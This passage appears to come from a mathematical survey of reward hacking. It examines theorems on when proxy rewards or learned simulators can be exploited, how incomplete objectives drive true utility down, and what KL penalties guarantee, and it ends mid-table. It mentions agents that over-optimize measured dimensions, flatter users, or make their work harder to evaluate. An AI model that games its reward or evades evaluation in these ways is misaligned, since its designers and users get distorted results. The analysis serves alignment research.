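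As the direction rotates through a full circle, the reward ties two policies whenever the direction is perpendicular to the line joining them, and their order reverses just past that point. Each of the six pairs of policies ties twice per turn, and no two of the joining lines are parallel, so the circle has 12 separate ties with 12 strict orderings between them. Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so half of the orderings are impossible. For example, no reward can put both "always" policies above both of the others, because that would violate the equation. Skalse and colleagues found the same number, 12 of 24, by computer.

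The general proof works the same way. Suppose V has no ties. Since −V reverses all of V's rankings, some ranking must be the first to change as the reward turns from V to −V, and it becomes a tie before it reverses. The reward at which this tie appears is the required proxy. It reverses none of V's rankings, so the pair is unhackable, but it has a tie that V lacks, so the two are not equivalent. If V has ties, a small turn may break one, which also gives an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to V.

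The proof can still fail if the path from V to −V passes through a trivial reward, which makes all the policies tie at once. In a plane, the path can go around the trivial rewards. If all the visit counts lie on one line, every path must pass through a trivial reward, so the proof fails.

### When can a proxy only merge distinctions?

The cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 0] is coarser than V because it gives the kitchen no value, but it is also finer because it ranks the attic above the kitchen, which V ties. A designer might prefer a proxy that only removes distinctions. Skalse and colleagues call U a simplification of V if it contradicts none of V's rankings, keeps all of V's ties and adds at least one more. For example, the proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of V = [1, 1.5, 2], because this V ties no two sets of rooms.

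Theorem 3 shows that a nontrivial simplification exists on a finite policy set exactly when the ties in V leave the proxy at least two directions in which to vary. Each tie is a constraint because the proxy must also value the tied policies equally. With only one direction left, the proxy can only be a rescaled V, so it needs a second to turn away from V without becoming trivial. A reward with no ties always has a nontrivial simplification, provided again that the visit counts don't all lie on one line. A reward that ties many policies with very different behavior may have none.

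The two-room robot's V has no simplification on the four deterministic policies. V gives "always go to the hall" and "swap rooms" the same return, 0. A simplification has to keep that tie, so H = W, and the equation above becomes H = 3S − 2K. Any further tie then makes all four returns equal.

This example also shows that the published condition needs the same correction as Theorem 2. As printed, Theorem 3 compares the number of independent differences among tied policies with the number of independent visit counts, minus 2. The four policies have three independent visit counts, and V's single tie gives one difference, so the printed condition is met and wrongly implies that a simplification exists. The condition should replace the number of independent visit counts with the number of independent differences between all the policies, which is two. The mistake does not affect the computed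 results for this environment, where Skalse and colleagues found that tying any three policies ties the fourth.

Linearity also limits which outcomes a proxy can treat as equally good. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer doesn't care about the attic as long as the bedroom and kitchen are clean, and so gives "all three rooms" the same reward as "bedroom and kitchen". If the reward is a sum over rooms, the attic must then be worth nothing. The proxy therefore gives no reward for cleaning the attic, even when the other rooms are dirty.

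### Some proxy is safe, but probably not the one in use

Theorem 2 shows that an unhackable proxy exists for each V, but not that a particular proxy is unhackable. To construct an unhackable one, a designer would already have to know V's rankings.

The two-room robot's faulty sensors, one with the hall bonus and one that registers arrivals in the kitchen, are both hackable when all policies are available. Only one of them remains hackable when the robot is restricted to the four deterministic policies.

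| Policy | Expected V | V plus hall bonus of 0.1 | Arrivals in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the kitchen | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay put | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Always go to the hall | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Swap rooms every step | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Restricting the set to deterministic policies makes the sensor with the hall bonus unhackable, though that proxy was already nearly harmless. It breaks V's tie between the last two policies but doesn't reverse any of V's rankings. This holds for any bonus up to 0.5, where "stay put" scores the same as "always go to the kitchen". The more dangerous arrivals sensor is still hackable because it ranks "swap rooms" first.

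If neither U nor V ties any policies, the pair is unhackable only when U ranks every pair of policies correctly. A reward model fitted to noisy data will almost never produce an exact tie between policies with different visit counts, so to be unhackable it must correctly rank every pair that V distinguishes. An environment with 100 states and 10 actions has 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. If their true returns all lie between 0 and 100 and no two are equal, some pair must differ by no more than about 10⁻⁹⁸. Almost any error in the proxy could reverse the order of two policies that close.

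Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, says the result for finite sets essentially comes from perturbing V so slightly that the proxy is almost the same as V on the given policies, and calls the result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". That seems right for learned rewards. The cleaning robot is a partial exception, because its V takes only four values, with gaps between them large enough that a usable proxy can leave out a whole room. A designer with a similarly coarse goal could write a usable proxy by hand, but would still have to keep the policy from randomizing.

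A designer can also settle for a weaker guarantee that compares only two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that the policy that is optimal for the learned reward is no worse than the reference policy under the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies that training passes through, but it does cover the comparison that matters most for deployment.

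### Infinite sets without an open subset

Some infinite sets of policies, such as a line in a plane, are too thin to contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues have no general theorem for these sets. Some of their examples behave like finite sets and others like sets that contain an open set.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true utilities (V) of 3, 2 and 0, and proxy rewards (U) of 3, 2 and 2. If the policy set consists of A and every mixture of B with C, the pair is unhackable, because every mixture has a U of 2 and a V of at most 2, while A has 3 on both. If the set instead consists of the mixtures of A with B and of A with C, the pair is hackable, because switching from B to an even mixture of A and C raises U from 2 to 2.5 but lowers V from 2 to 1.5. Both sets are made of line segments and the rewards are the same, so the difference comes from which outcomes the policy can mix.

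### What about a neural network?

A neural network's policies vary continuously with its parameters, so they don't look like a finite set. They usually don't contain an open set either. For each state, the space of all stationary policies has one dimension fewer than there are actions. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and each is a state. The policies of a network with a trillion parameters form a surface with at most a trillion dimensions in this space. The maps that ordinary networks compute are too smooth to fill a space of higher dimension, though some continuous maps can. The surface therefore contains no open set, just as a sheet of paper contains no ball, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

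Computers store parameters with finite precision, so the network technically has only finitely many possible policies and Theorem 2 applies. This offers little reassurance, because the theorem only guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists.

Restricting policies to a few parameters can make a proxy safe. Suppose the two-room robot's policy has one parameter, p, the probability that it goes to the kitchen at each step, whichever room it is in. Expected V is then 0.5p + p², which increases with p. The sensor with the hall bonus adds 0.05(1 − p) + 0.1(1 − p)², and the total still increases with p, so this proxy ranks all of these infinitely many policies exactly as V does. The arrivals sensor ranks them differently. Its expected reward U is 1.5p − p², which peaks at p = 0.75, so reducing p from 1 to 0.75 raises U from 0.5 to about 0.56 but lowers V from 1.5 to about 0.94.

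If a second parameter lets the robot use different probabilities in the two rooms, the network can represent every stationary policy. Theorem 1 then applies, and both sensors are hackable.

A large network has far more than one parameter but far fewer than the policy space has dimensions. A short derivation, separate from the published theorems, covers this case. Let $g_U$ and $g_V$ be the gradients of expected U and expected V with respect to the network's parameters at some interior point. They are the directions in which each rises fastest. Suppose that both are nonzero and that neither is a positive multiple of the other, so that the angle φ between them is greater than zero. Consider a small step in the direction

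$$d = \frac{g_U}{\|g_U\|} - \frac{g_V}{\|g_V\|}.$$

To first order, the changes in U and V are proportional to

$$d\cdot g_U = \|g_U\|(1-\cos\varphi) > 0, \qquad d\cdot g_V = -\|g_V\|(1-\cos\varphi) < 0.$$

If the step is small enough, the higher-order terms don't matter, so U rises and V falls. The starting policy and the new one then form a conflict, so the pair of rewards is hackable on the network's policies. The argument requires only that both expected rewards be differentiable at the starting policy, however many dimensions the policy space has.

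This conclusion fails only if the two gradients point the same way wherever both are nonzero, which would be a remarkable coincidence when there are many parameters. With N parameters, it imposes N − 1 separate conditions at each such point. Since U = V + X, the gradient of the expected error would always have to lie along the gradient of V. With one parameter there are no such conditions and only the sign matters, which is why the one-parameter robot could be an exception. For a network with billions of parameters, and errors with no special relation to true utility, the gradients will almost certainly point in different directions at one point or more.

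However, the derivation doesn't imply that training takes the harmful step. Ordinary gradient ascent follows $g_U$, which to first order raises V whenever φ is less than 90 degrees. A random small step raises U and lowers V with probability φ/360, which is small if the gradients nearly agree. So networks are in much the same position as unrestricted policies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same calculus to prove its Theorem 1, but only Lemma 2, the half of the proof which shows that a conflict exists where the gradients diverge, carries over to parameters. The other half, Lemma 3, shows that the rankings are identical if the gradients agree throughout an open set of policies. Its proof relies on policies with equal return forming a connected set. They do when all the policies that randomize over every action are available, but they may not for a network.

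For example, suppose one parameter moves the policy from outcome A through outcome C to outcome B. Let V be 3 for A, 0 for C and 2 for B, and let U be 2 for A, 0 for C and 3 for B. Both rewards fall from A to C and rise from C to B, so their gradients always agree in sign. But V ranks A above B, while U ranks B above A. So although comparing gradients can prove that a network's reward is hackable, it can't prove that the reward is safe, even if the gradients agree everywhere.

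*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), which trains language models for symbolic planning, uses a related quantity. It subtracts a positive multiple of the gradient of task correctness from the gradient of the training objective. The remainder gives the part of the first-order gain from a small parameter change that correctness doesn't explain. Some multiple makes the remainder zero exactly when the two gradients are positively proportional. The paper also considers a design in which the model that writes plans shares most of its parameters with a judge model and an editor model, and counts only changes to the shared parameters that are neutral for the judge and the editor. This restricts the directions of change as well as the policies. A conflict then remains if the two gradients, projected onto the allowed directions, still point different ways.

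### When the simulator is wrong and the reward is right

The same questions arise when the reward function is perfect but the agent plans inside a learned simulator, or world model, with some incorrect transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the simulator exploitable if it and the true environment rank two policies in opposite orders. It proves that the simulator is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set, unless the simulator and the environment rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. As with hacking, keeping only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help.

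Exploiting a simulator and hacking a reward are closely related but not interchangeable. If a simulator and the true environment disagree about two policies, we can build a proxy reward that conflicts with V on the same two policies by using the difference between their visit counts in the true environment. But we can't always build such a simulator from a conflicting proxy reward. If the reward depends only on the action, and each policy always takes the same action, then a simulator's errors about where the robot goes next don't change any return, although a wrong reward still would.

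The guarantee for finite sets also fails for simulators. The paper's counterexample has two rooms and two actions, which we can picture as a robot wiping and sweeping. The robot earns 1 for wiping in the kitchen or sweeping in the hall, and is equally likely to start in either room. One policy does the right chore in both rooms, another does the wrong chore in both, and a third always wipes. Whatever the simulator predicts about how the robot moves between rooms, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing and the third earns something in between. Every simulator therefore ranks the three policies as the environment does, which rules out an unexploitable simulator with different rankings.

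The paper presents this as bad news because it rules out the hoped-for extension of Theorem 2. But for someone who has to use an imperfect simulator, the example is completely safe, because every simulator ranks the policies correctly. The example only rules out a simulator that ranks policies differently from the environment without contradicting it, and nobody needs such a simulator if the ranking is already right. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite policy sets do allow one.

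It obtains a more useful guarantee by ignoring small conflicts. With rewards between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities, measured by total variation distance (the most by which the simulator can misjudge the probability of any set of next states). Let ε be the designer's tolerance, the margin that a conflict must exceed under both the simulator and the environment. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. No conflict of that size exists if

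$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is the safe horizon. With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, it is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends it only to 101 steps.

The proof uses an earlier result that bounds how far a simulator can misjudge a single policy. The bound is B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), where h is the effective horizon, and it is exactly 1 for h = 11 and δ = 0.01. A conflict in which both preferences exceed ε requires the misjudgments of the two policies to add up to more than 2ε. Their sum is at most 2B, so there is no such conflict if B is at most ε.

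The bound can't be improved in general, because one simple environment attains it, but it is often much larger than the largest actual conflict. The paper tests it on small examples with an effective horizon of 10, where no return can exceed 10. For one badly wrong simulator, the bound is 8.79, while the largest actual conflict is 0.66. For a simulator that ranks the tested policies perfectly, the bound is still 5.58.

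The same argument allows a longer horizon when the reward is wrong instead of the simulator. If the proxy is off by at most e per step, any policy's proxy return differs from its true return by at most e/(1 − γ), so there is no conflict larger than ε if the effective horizon is at most ε/e. With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, that is 100 steps instead of 11. The horizon is longer because a wrong reward adds an error of at most e at each step, whereas a wrong transition can leave the agent in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

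Both guarantees hold on every set of policies, including the set of all policies and the set of policies that any given network can represent, so the designer doesn't have to restrict the policies. The designer instead needs a bound on the error for every action in every state, including states that the training data never covered.

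## When does optimizing an incomplete objective make true utility arbitrarily low?

A hackable proxy may do little harm in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result for proxies that omit part of what people value, and it holds whichever route the optimizer takes. Its conditions concern how the omitted things trade off against the measured ones and how far the omitted things can fall.

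### What happens to attributes the proxy doesn't mention

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute people care about. There are no policies or probabilities. True utility V(s) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states are feasible. C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so once the resource runs out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

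The designer gives a robot a proxy U that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and increases with each attribute it includes. The robot moves the state continuously within the feasible set until U approaches its highest feasible value. The model does not specify which path the state takes.

Theorem 1 shows that if the state settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the robot could spend on an attribute that the proxy does mention. The new state would be feasible and have a higher U, which is impossible because U is already at its maximum in the final state.

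Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such an end state may even be optimal. That depends on what the unmentioned attributes were worth.

### When is the loss unbounded?

Suppose two attributes, s₁ and s₂, both start at 0 and must satisfy s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0. The proxy is s₁, so the robot lowers s₂ to its floor and raises s₁ by the same amount. If the floor is −5, the final state is (5, −5). Three true utilities give very different results.

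| True utility V | At the start | Floor of −1 | Floor of −5 | Floor of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ + s₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₁ + 2s₂ | 0 | −1 | −5 | −10 |
| −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂) | −2 | −3.1 | −148 | −22,026 |

With V = s₁ + s₂, the two attributes are perfect substitutes and the designer loses nothing. With the exponential utility, each further unit of s₁ adds less utility than the last, and each further unit taken from s₂ reduces utility by more.

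Theorem 2 separates these cases by requiring that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with V ≥ u, ignoring the floors, be compact (closed and bounded). Continuity already makes the set closed, so it only needs to be bounded, meaning that every state far enough away in any direction is infeasible or has utility below u. The exponential utility meets this condition. For instance, no feasible state with V ≥ −10 has s₂ below about −2.3. The sum s₁ + s₂ fails because the states (t, −t) all have utility 0, however large t is.

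By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every unmentioned attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute ensures that optimization drives V to u or below. One direction of the proof reuses the swap from Theorem 1. Let B be the lowest value of the unmentioned attribute in any feasible state with V ≥ u, and suppose the attribute's floor is below B. Among the feasible states with V ≥ u, pick one with the highest proxy reward, which exists because the set is compact. The unmentioned attribute is above its floor in that state, so the robot can trade some of it for a mentioned attribute and raise the proxy reward further. The new state has a higher proxy reward than any state with V ≥ u, so its V must be below u. Once the robot's proxy reward stays above the maximum for states with V ≥ u, V stays below u. In the example, B is about −2.3 for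 u = −10, so any floor below B guarantees a final utility below −10.

For the other half, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if one of these sets is unbounded, they can construct a proxy and a route along which V keeps returning to u or higher. This shows only that some proxy avoids a lasting fall below u. With V = s₁ + 2s₂ and floors of −5, optimizing s₁ lowers V from 0 to −5, while optimizing s₂ raises it to 5. A designer whose utility fails the compactness condition may therefore still have picked a harmful proxy like s₁.

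The phrase "arbitrarily low" also needs care, because the floor that the theorem requires depends on u. Once the floors are fixed, V cannot fall below its value with every attribute at its floor. The theorem therefore describes a series of worlds with lower and lower floors, and the losses grow without limit across that series.

A utility on a bounded scale can't satisfy the condition. If V never falls below 0, every feasible state has V ≥ 0, and without floors the feasible states extend downwards forever. But the proof still works for one utility level at a time. If the states with V ≥ 0.1 form a bounded set, low enough floors ensure that V ends at 0.1 or less.

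Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define an attribute's sensitivity as its marginal utility divided by its marginal use of the resource, which is roughly how much utility one more unit of the resource would add. If V and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the marginal use of the resource never gets close to zero, compactness follows when every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows. Diminishing returns or rising costs can both produce this. The sensitivity of s₁ is exp(−s₁) for the exponential utility, which falls to zero as s₁ grows, but it is always 1 for the sum.

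### Does the recommender example fit the theorem?

In their content platform example, V is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state has each attribute at 5, for a utility of 20.

Suppose the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, so V = 18. Its proxy is revenue plus engagement. If the robot first uses up the spare resource and then reduces diversity and well-being equally, V rises to 20 and then falls. If no attribute can fall below zero, the platform ends with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and V at 14.1. The loss is less than a third of the best attainable utility. If all four attributes had started at 1, V would have risen from 4 to 14.1.

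Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but it doesn't if the attributes can go below zero, because a sum of squares isn't increasing there. Lowering well-being from 0 to −1 uses up resource instead of freeing it. The robot therefore leaves the unmentioned attributes at zero even if their lower limits are far below that, and V still ends at 14.1. This contradicts the conclusion of Theorem 1.

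A small change to the example makes the loss unbounded. Each attribute still uses resources equal to its square when it is positive, but now uses resources equal to its value when it is negative, so lowering well-being from 0 to −1 frees one unit. With floors of −50 for the two unmentioned attributes, the robot raises revenue and engagement to 10 each, and V ends at −80. The result therefore depends on whether the platform could keep earning more by making its community actively worse off. The theorem assumes that it could, but only evidence about real platforms can show whether this is true.

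### What if the proxy mentions everything?

A designer who lists every attribute can still end up with a proxy that is simpler than true utility in some other way. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximizing a proxy is harmful. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth criticizes the original model for considering only proxies that drop attributes.

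Cross and colleagues study these "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute but may weigh them differently from V. They assume that the feasible set is bounded. The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Their Theorem 6.1 shows that some tradeoff proxy drives V to η or below, under every optimizer they allow, if and only if V is η or less somewhere on this frontier.

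On the recommender platform with floors of zero, the frontier includes the state where ad revenue is 10 and everything else is 0, which gives V = 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes can therefore do worse than the one that omitted two and ended at V = 14.1. For example, if it gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others, it ends at about V = 10.3.

The two-attribute example shows that the shape of a proxy can matter more than its weights. Let V be the exponential utility again, with floors of −5. The proxy s₁ + 0.99s₂ weights both attributes almost equally, but optimizing it drives s₂ to its floor and V to −148. The proxy −exp(−s₁) − 2exp(−s₂) gives s₂ twice its proper weight, yet V ends at −2.12, close to its maximum of −2. A linear proxy has no diminishing returns, so nothing stops the robot from lowering one attribute to its floor to raise the other.

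These results are weaker than Theorem 2 in that they show only that a catastrophic proxy exists, whereas Theorem 2 covers every incomplete proxy. Cross and colleagues also prove that no test of average accuracy can exclude catastrophic proxies in a continuous world, because a proxy can match V almost everywhere and have a thin spike at the worst state. They describe this construction as not particularly natural and make no claim about how often training would produce such a proxy.

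### Unmeasured work gets less effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion about neglect by adapting a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which an employee neglects tasks that the employer can't easily measure. In their version, an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each. V is a weighted sum of the qualities. The evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent behaves as if it maximized a blend of the evaluation and V. They call the weight on the evaluation the "alignment gap".

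Under their Proposition 1, no unmeasured dimension gets more effort than in the best allocation, and V falls short of its best value. The evaluation adds weight only to the measured dimensions, so effort moves towards them.

The recommender platform is a special case. If quality is the square root of effort and the budget is 100, the squares of the qualities add up to at most 100. If the evaluation covers revenue and engagement at their true weights and the alignment gap is one half, the agent spends 40 units of effort on each measured attribute and 10 on each of the others, instead of 25 on each. V is then 19.0, compared with a best value of 20. As the gap approaches 1, V falls towards 14.1. The loss is bounded because the quality of a neglected attribute can't go below zero.

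Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 needs more than their axioms, which they present as ones that no alignment researcher could deny. It also needs their model's assumption that the evaluation ignores some dimensions of quality entirely. The axiom on evaluation requires only that it have fewer dimensions than quality does. V is a single number, so an evaluator that reported V exactly would satisfy that axiom and cause no distortion.

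A strict loss also requires that the best allocation put some effort into every dimension. Suppose V = 10 ln(1 + e₁) + ln(1 + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the efforts, the budget is 1, and the evaluation covers only e₁. The best allocation and the agent's allocation both put the whole budget into e₁, so nothing is lost.

They also propose a "distortion index" to predict which behaviors a reward model will exaggerate, such as flattering the user. The index is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the true weight, and they claim that a measured dimension gets too much effort whenever its index exceeds 1. This is not true in general because dimensions compete for the same budget. For example, if three dimensions are equally valuable, output grows as the square root of effort, and the indices are 1.1, 3 and 0.5, the dimension with an index of 1.1 gets 12% of the effort instead of the ideal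 third. The index still shows which dimensions gain effort relative to others.

Their Proposition 2 is about agents with many tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. The number of dimensions therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. They correctly conclude that if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than that, the share of dimensions that is measured shrinks towards zero. But they also conclude that distortion must keep getting worse, and their proof relies on distortion always rising as coverage falls. Proposition 1 doesn't establish this, and distortion disappears when the evaluation measures nothing, because the agent's weights are then proportional to the true ones.

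The following figures are for a case where every pair of tools interacts, evaluators can make ten measurements per tool, and all dimensions are equally valuable. As before, the alignment gap is one half and quality is the square root of effort.

| Tools | Dimensions of quality | Measured dimensions | Share of best V lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 55 | 0% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

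In this model, the agent's concern for V is a fixed part of its behavior, and only evaluation distorts it. The last row of the table and the propositions both depend on the assumption that an agent would do unmeasured work well of its own accord.

### Limiting side effects and updating the proxy

The second half of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* keeps the compactness condition, so optimizing a fixed proxy still makes true utility arbitrarily low, but it changes what the robot may do or how long it keeps the same proxy. It also assumes that V is concave, C is convex, and both are smooth.

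One change is to forbid the robot from altering the unmentioned attributes. If the proxy is V with those attributes fixed at their starting values, proxy reward equals true utility in every state the robot can reach. On the recommender platform that starts at V = 18, the robot keeps diversity and well-being at 6 and raises revenue and engagement to 3.74 each, so V ends at 19.5.

This guarantee holds only if the designer weights the mentioned attributes correctly. If the proxy puts nearly all its weight on revenue, the robot raises revenue to about 5.3 and lets engagement fall almost to zero. V ends near 17.3, below where it started. The guarantee also requires the robot to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard.

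Their other change lets a person inspect the state at regular intervals and either send a new proxy or switch the robot off. This doesn't help in the worst case, because the robot could destroy much of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning roughly that it lowers an omitted attribute only to use the freed resource to increase the proxy.

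Under Theorem 3, the proxy for an efficient robot should use the attributes with the highest sensitivities. Close to the current state, any increase in this proxy increases V, because the robot moves resources from where they add little utility to where they add more. The person has to update the proxy before the robot leaves the region where this holds, so the robot must not change the world faster than the person can react.

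On the platform, sensitivity is 1/(2s), so revenue and engagement at 3 are twice as sensitive as diversity and well-being at 6. Revenue plus engagement is therefore the right starting proxy. If the robot takes only from diversity, then revenue, engagement and diversity meet at 4.62, with well-being still at 6 and V at 19.86. The guarantee no longer holds at that point, because three attributes tie for most sensitive and the proxy can include only two.

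Combining both changes removes this obstacle. At each step, the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best feasible state, which on the platform means 5 for each attribute. The person doesn't have to write down a complete objective, but does have to know which attributes currently matter most and least, including any that are hard to measure.

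### How much information does a safe objective need?

If the designer can't update the proxy, the alternative is to put enough information into it at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a lower bound on how much information this requires. True utility in the paper's model lies between −1 and 1, so it can't become arbitrarily low. The paper instead defines catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance.

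An agent that knows neither its environment nor its designer's goals will usually do nothing important. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, falls over and lies there. The best expected utility from such an agent is called the "contemporary value". An agent that understands its environment perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something useless to people. The best expected utility from this second agent is called the "primordial value" and is assumed to be much lower. A catastrophe is defined as performance below some threshold between the two values.

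Theirs is a theorem about rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. The bound is

$$\text{bits about } V \text{ in the proxy} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right).$$

Here v is the safety threshold, and q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of utility in that case. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring it about. The attainability p is the highest of these chances. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the expression in parentheses is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a thousand, the proxy needs at least 2,300 bits.

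The factor 1/p arises because the designer fixes the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be attainable. In a simplified version, outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and only one group is attainable. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For the agent to be reliably safe, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in most of the groups, and information about one group doesn't help with another.

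With an attainability of one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a modest amount of text, but a human choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need billions of comparisons. Marklund and colleagues give far larger figures for a coding agent, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits can pick one out, however long its description.

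The bound also assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in their Theorem 2 by grouping outcomes into cells with equal utility. The bound then depends on the attainability of a whole cell rather than of a single outcome. They argue that this needn't help, since similar outcomes may be attainable in exactly the same environments.

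The bound is much lower if the agent can always reach some cell. For example, if the agent can end the run at any time and all such endings have the same utility, the attainability p is 1 and the bound falls to 2.3 bits. A safe objective might still need more information than that, but the theorem no longer shows that it does. The strength of the bound depends on whether people's goals divide the future into a vast number of unrelated cases, none of which the agent can count on reaching.

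### Can limits on capability make a crude proxy useful?

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty of weight β keeps it near that mixture. However few bits the proxy may convey, some choice of proxy and β gives an expected utility above the contemporary value. The result requires only that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that the starting policies sometimes differ in true utility.

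The proof uses a proxy U equal to ηV plus independent random noise, where V is true utility and η is small, so the proxy carries little information about V. As optimization pressure, 1/β, rises from zero, expected true utility first changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V across the starting policies. Because the noise is independent of V, this covariance is on average η times the variance of V. That is positive, so a small amount of optimization helps. If the errors were negatively correlated with V strongly enough to make the covariance negative, even a small amount would do harm.

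The theorem establishes only that optimization helps at first, not that a moderate amount is best, as its name suggests. Suppose there are two policies, with true utilities V of 1 and 0, and the proxy is 0.1V plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing at random gives an expected utility of 0.5. With no penalty, the agent chooses the better policy 52.8% of the time, and more optimization pressure never lowers expected utility in this example. The eventual decline comes from the information bound, which matters when there are many possible outcomes and each is rarely attainable.

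Limiting capability also limits what the agent can achieve, and the right limit is hard to find without knowing V. On the recommender platform that starts at V = 18, it is best to stop when all four attributes equal 5, but the proxy reward rises steadily from 6 to 14.1 and so doesn't show where to stop. Marklund and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit capability, but they see learning people's preferences during deployment as a way to reduce risk while giving up less value.

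Limiting an agent's capability has no benefit in the part of the model that Wang and Huang prove results about. A larger effort budget never reduces the effort on any dimension, measured or not, so V rises with capability even though the allocation stays distorted. They conjecture, but don't prove, that above some capability threshold an agent will start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that V may then fall as capability grows. Their argument requires extra assumptions about how evaluation degrades, and they haven't verified in general that the net benefit of manipulation changes with capability in the way it needs.

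## What does a KL penalty guarantee when reward errors are light-tailed?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot increases a fixed proxy as much as possible. With a KL penalty, the optimizer stops earlier, when the gain in proxy reward no longer exceeds the added penalty for diverging from the base policy. If the error is independent of true utility and its tail is light enough, true utility rises exactly as it would without the error. If the error isn't independent, a light tail still limits the harm it can do but doesn't guarantee any improvement.

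### The policy that maximizes the penalized reward

With a penalty of weight β, the training goal is E[U] − β·KL. The best policy takes the base policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(U/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_\beta(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{U(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{U/\beta}\right].$$

To check this, solve the formula for ln π₀ and substitute the result into the training goal. For every policy π,

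$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right is the same for all policies. The second is zero for π_β and negative for any other policy, so π_β is the unique optimum, provided Z is finite.

The formula applies to each prompt separately. Only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt can change the policy, because if the reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, Z grows by the same factor as the weights.

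### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose that, among the base policy's answers to a prompt, the error X is independent of the true utility V. Since U = V + X, the weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and independence lets us average the two factors separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V e^{V/\beta}]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{V/\beta}]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V e^{V/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{V/\beta}]}.$$

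The error has dropped out. What remains is the expected utility of a policy trained on V itself with the same β.

For example, suppose one answer in ten is good (V = 1 instead of 0) and the reward model independently overrates one answer in ten by 1. With β = 0.5, each point of proxy reward multiplies an answer's weight by e², or about 7.4.

| Answer | Base probability | Weight | New probability |
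|---|---|---|---|
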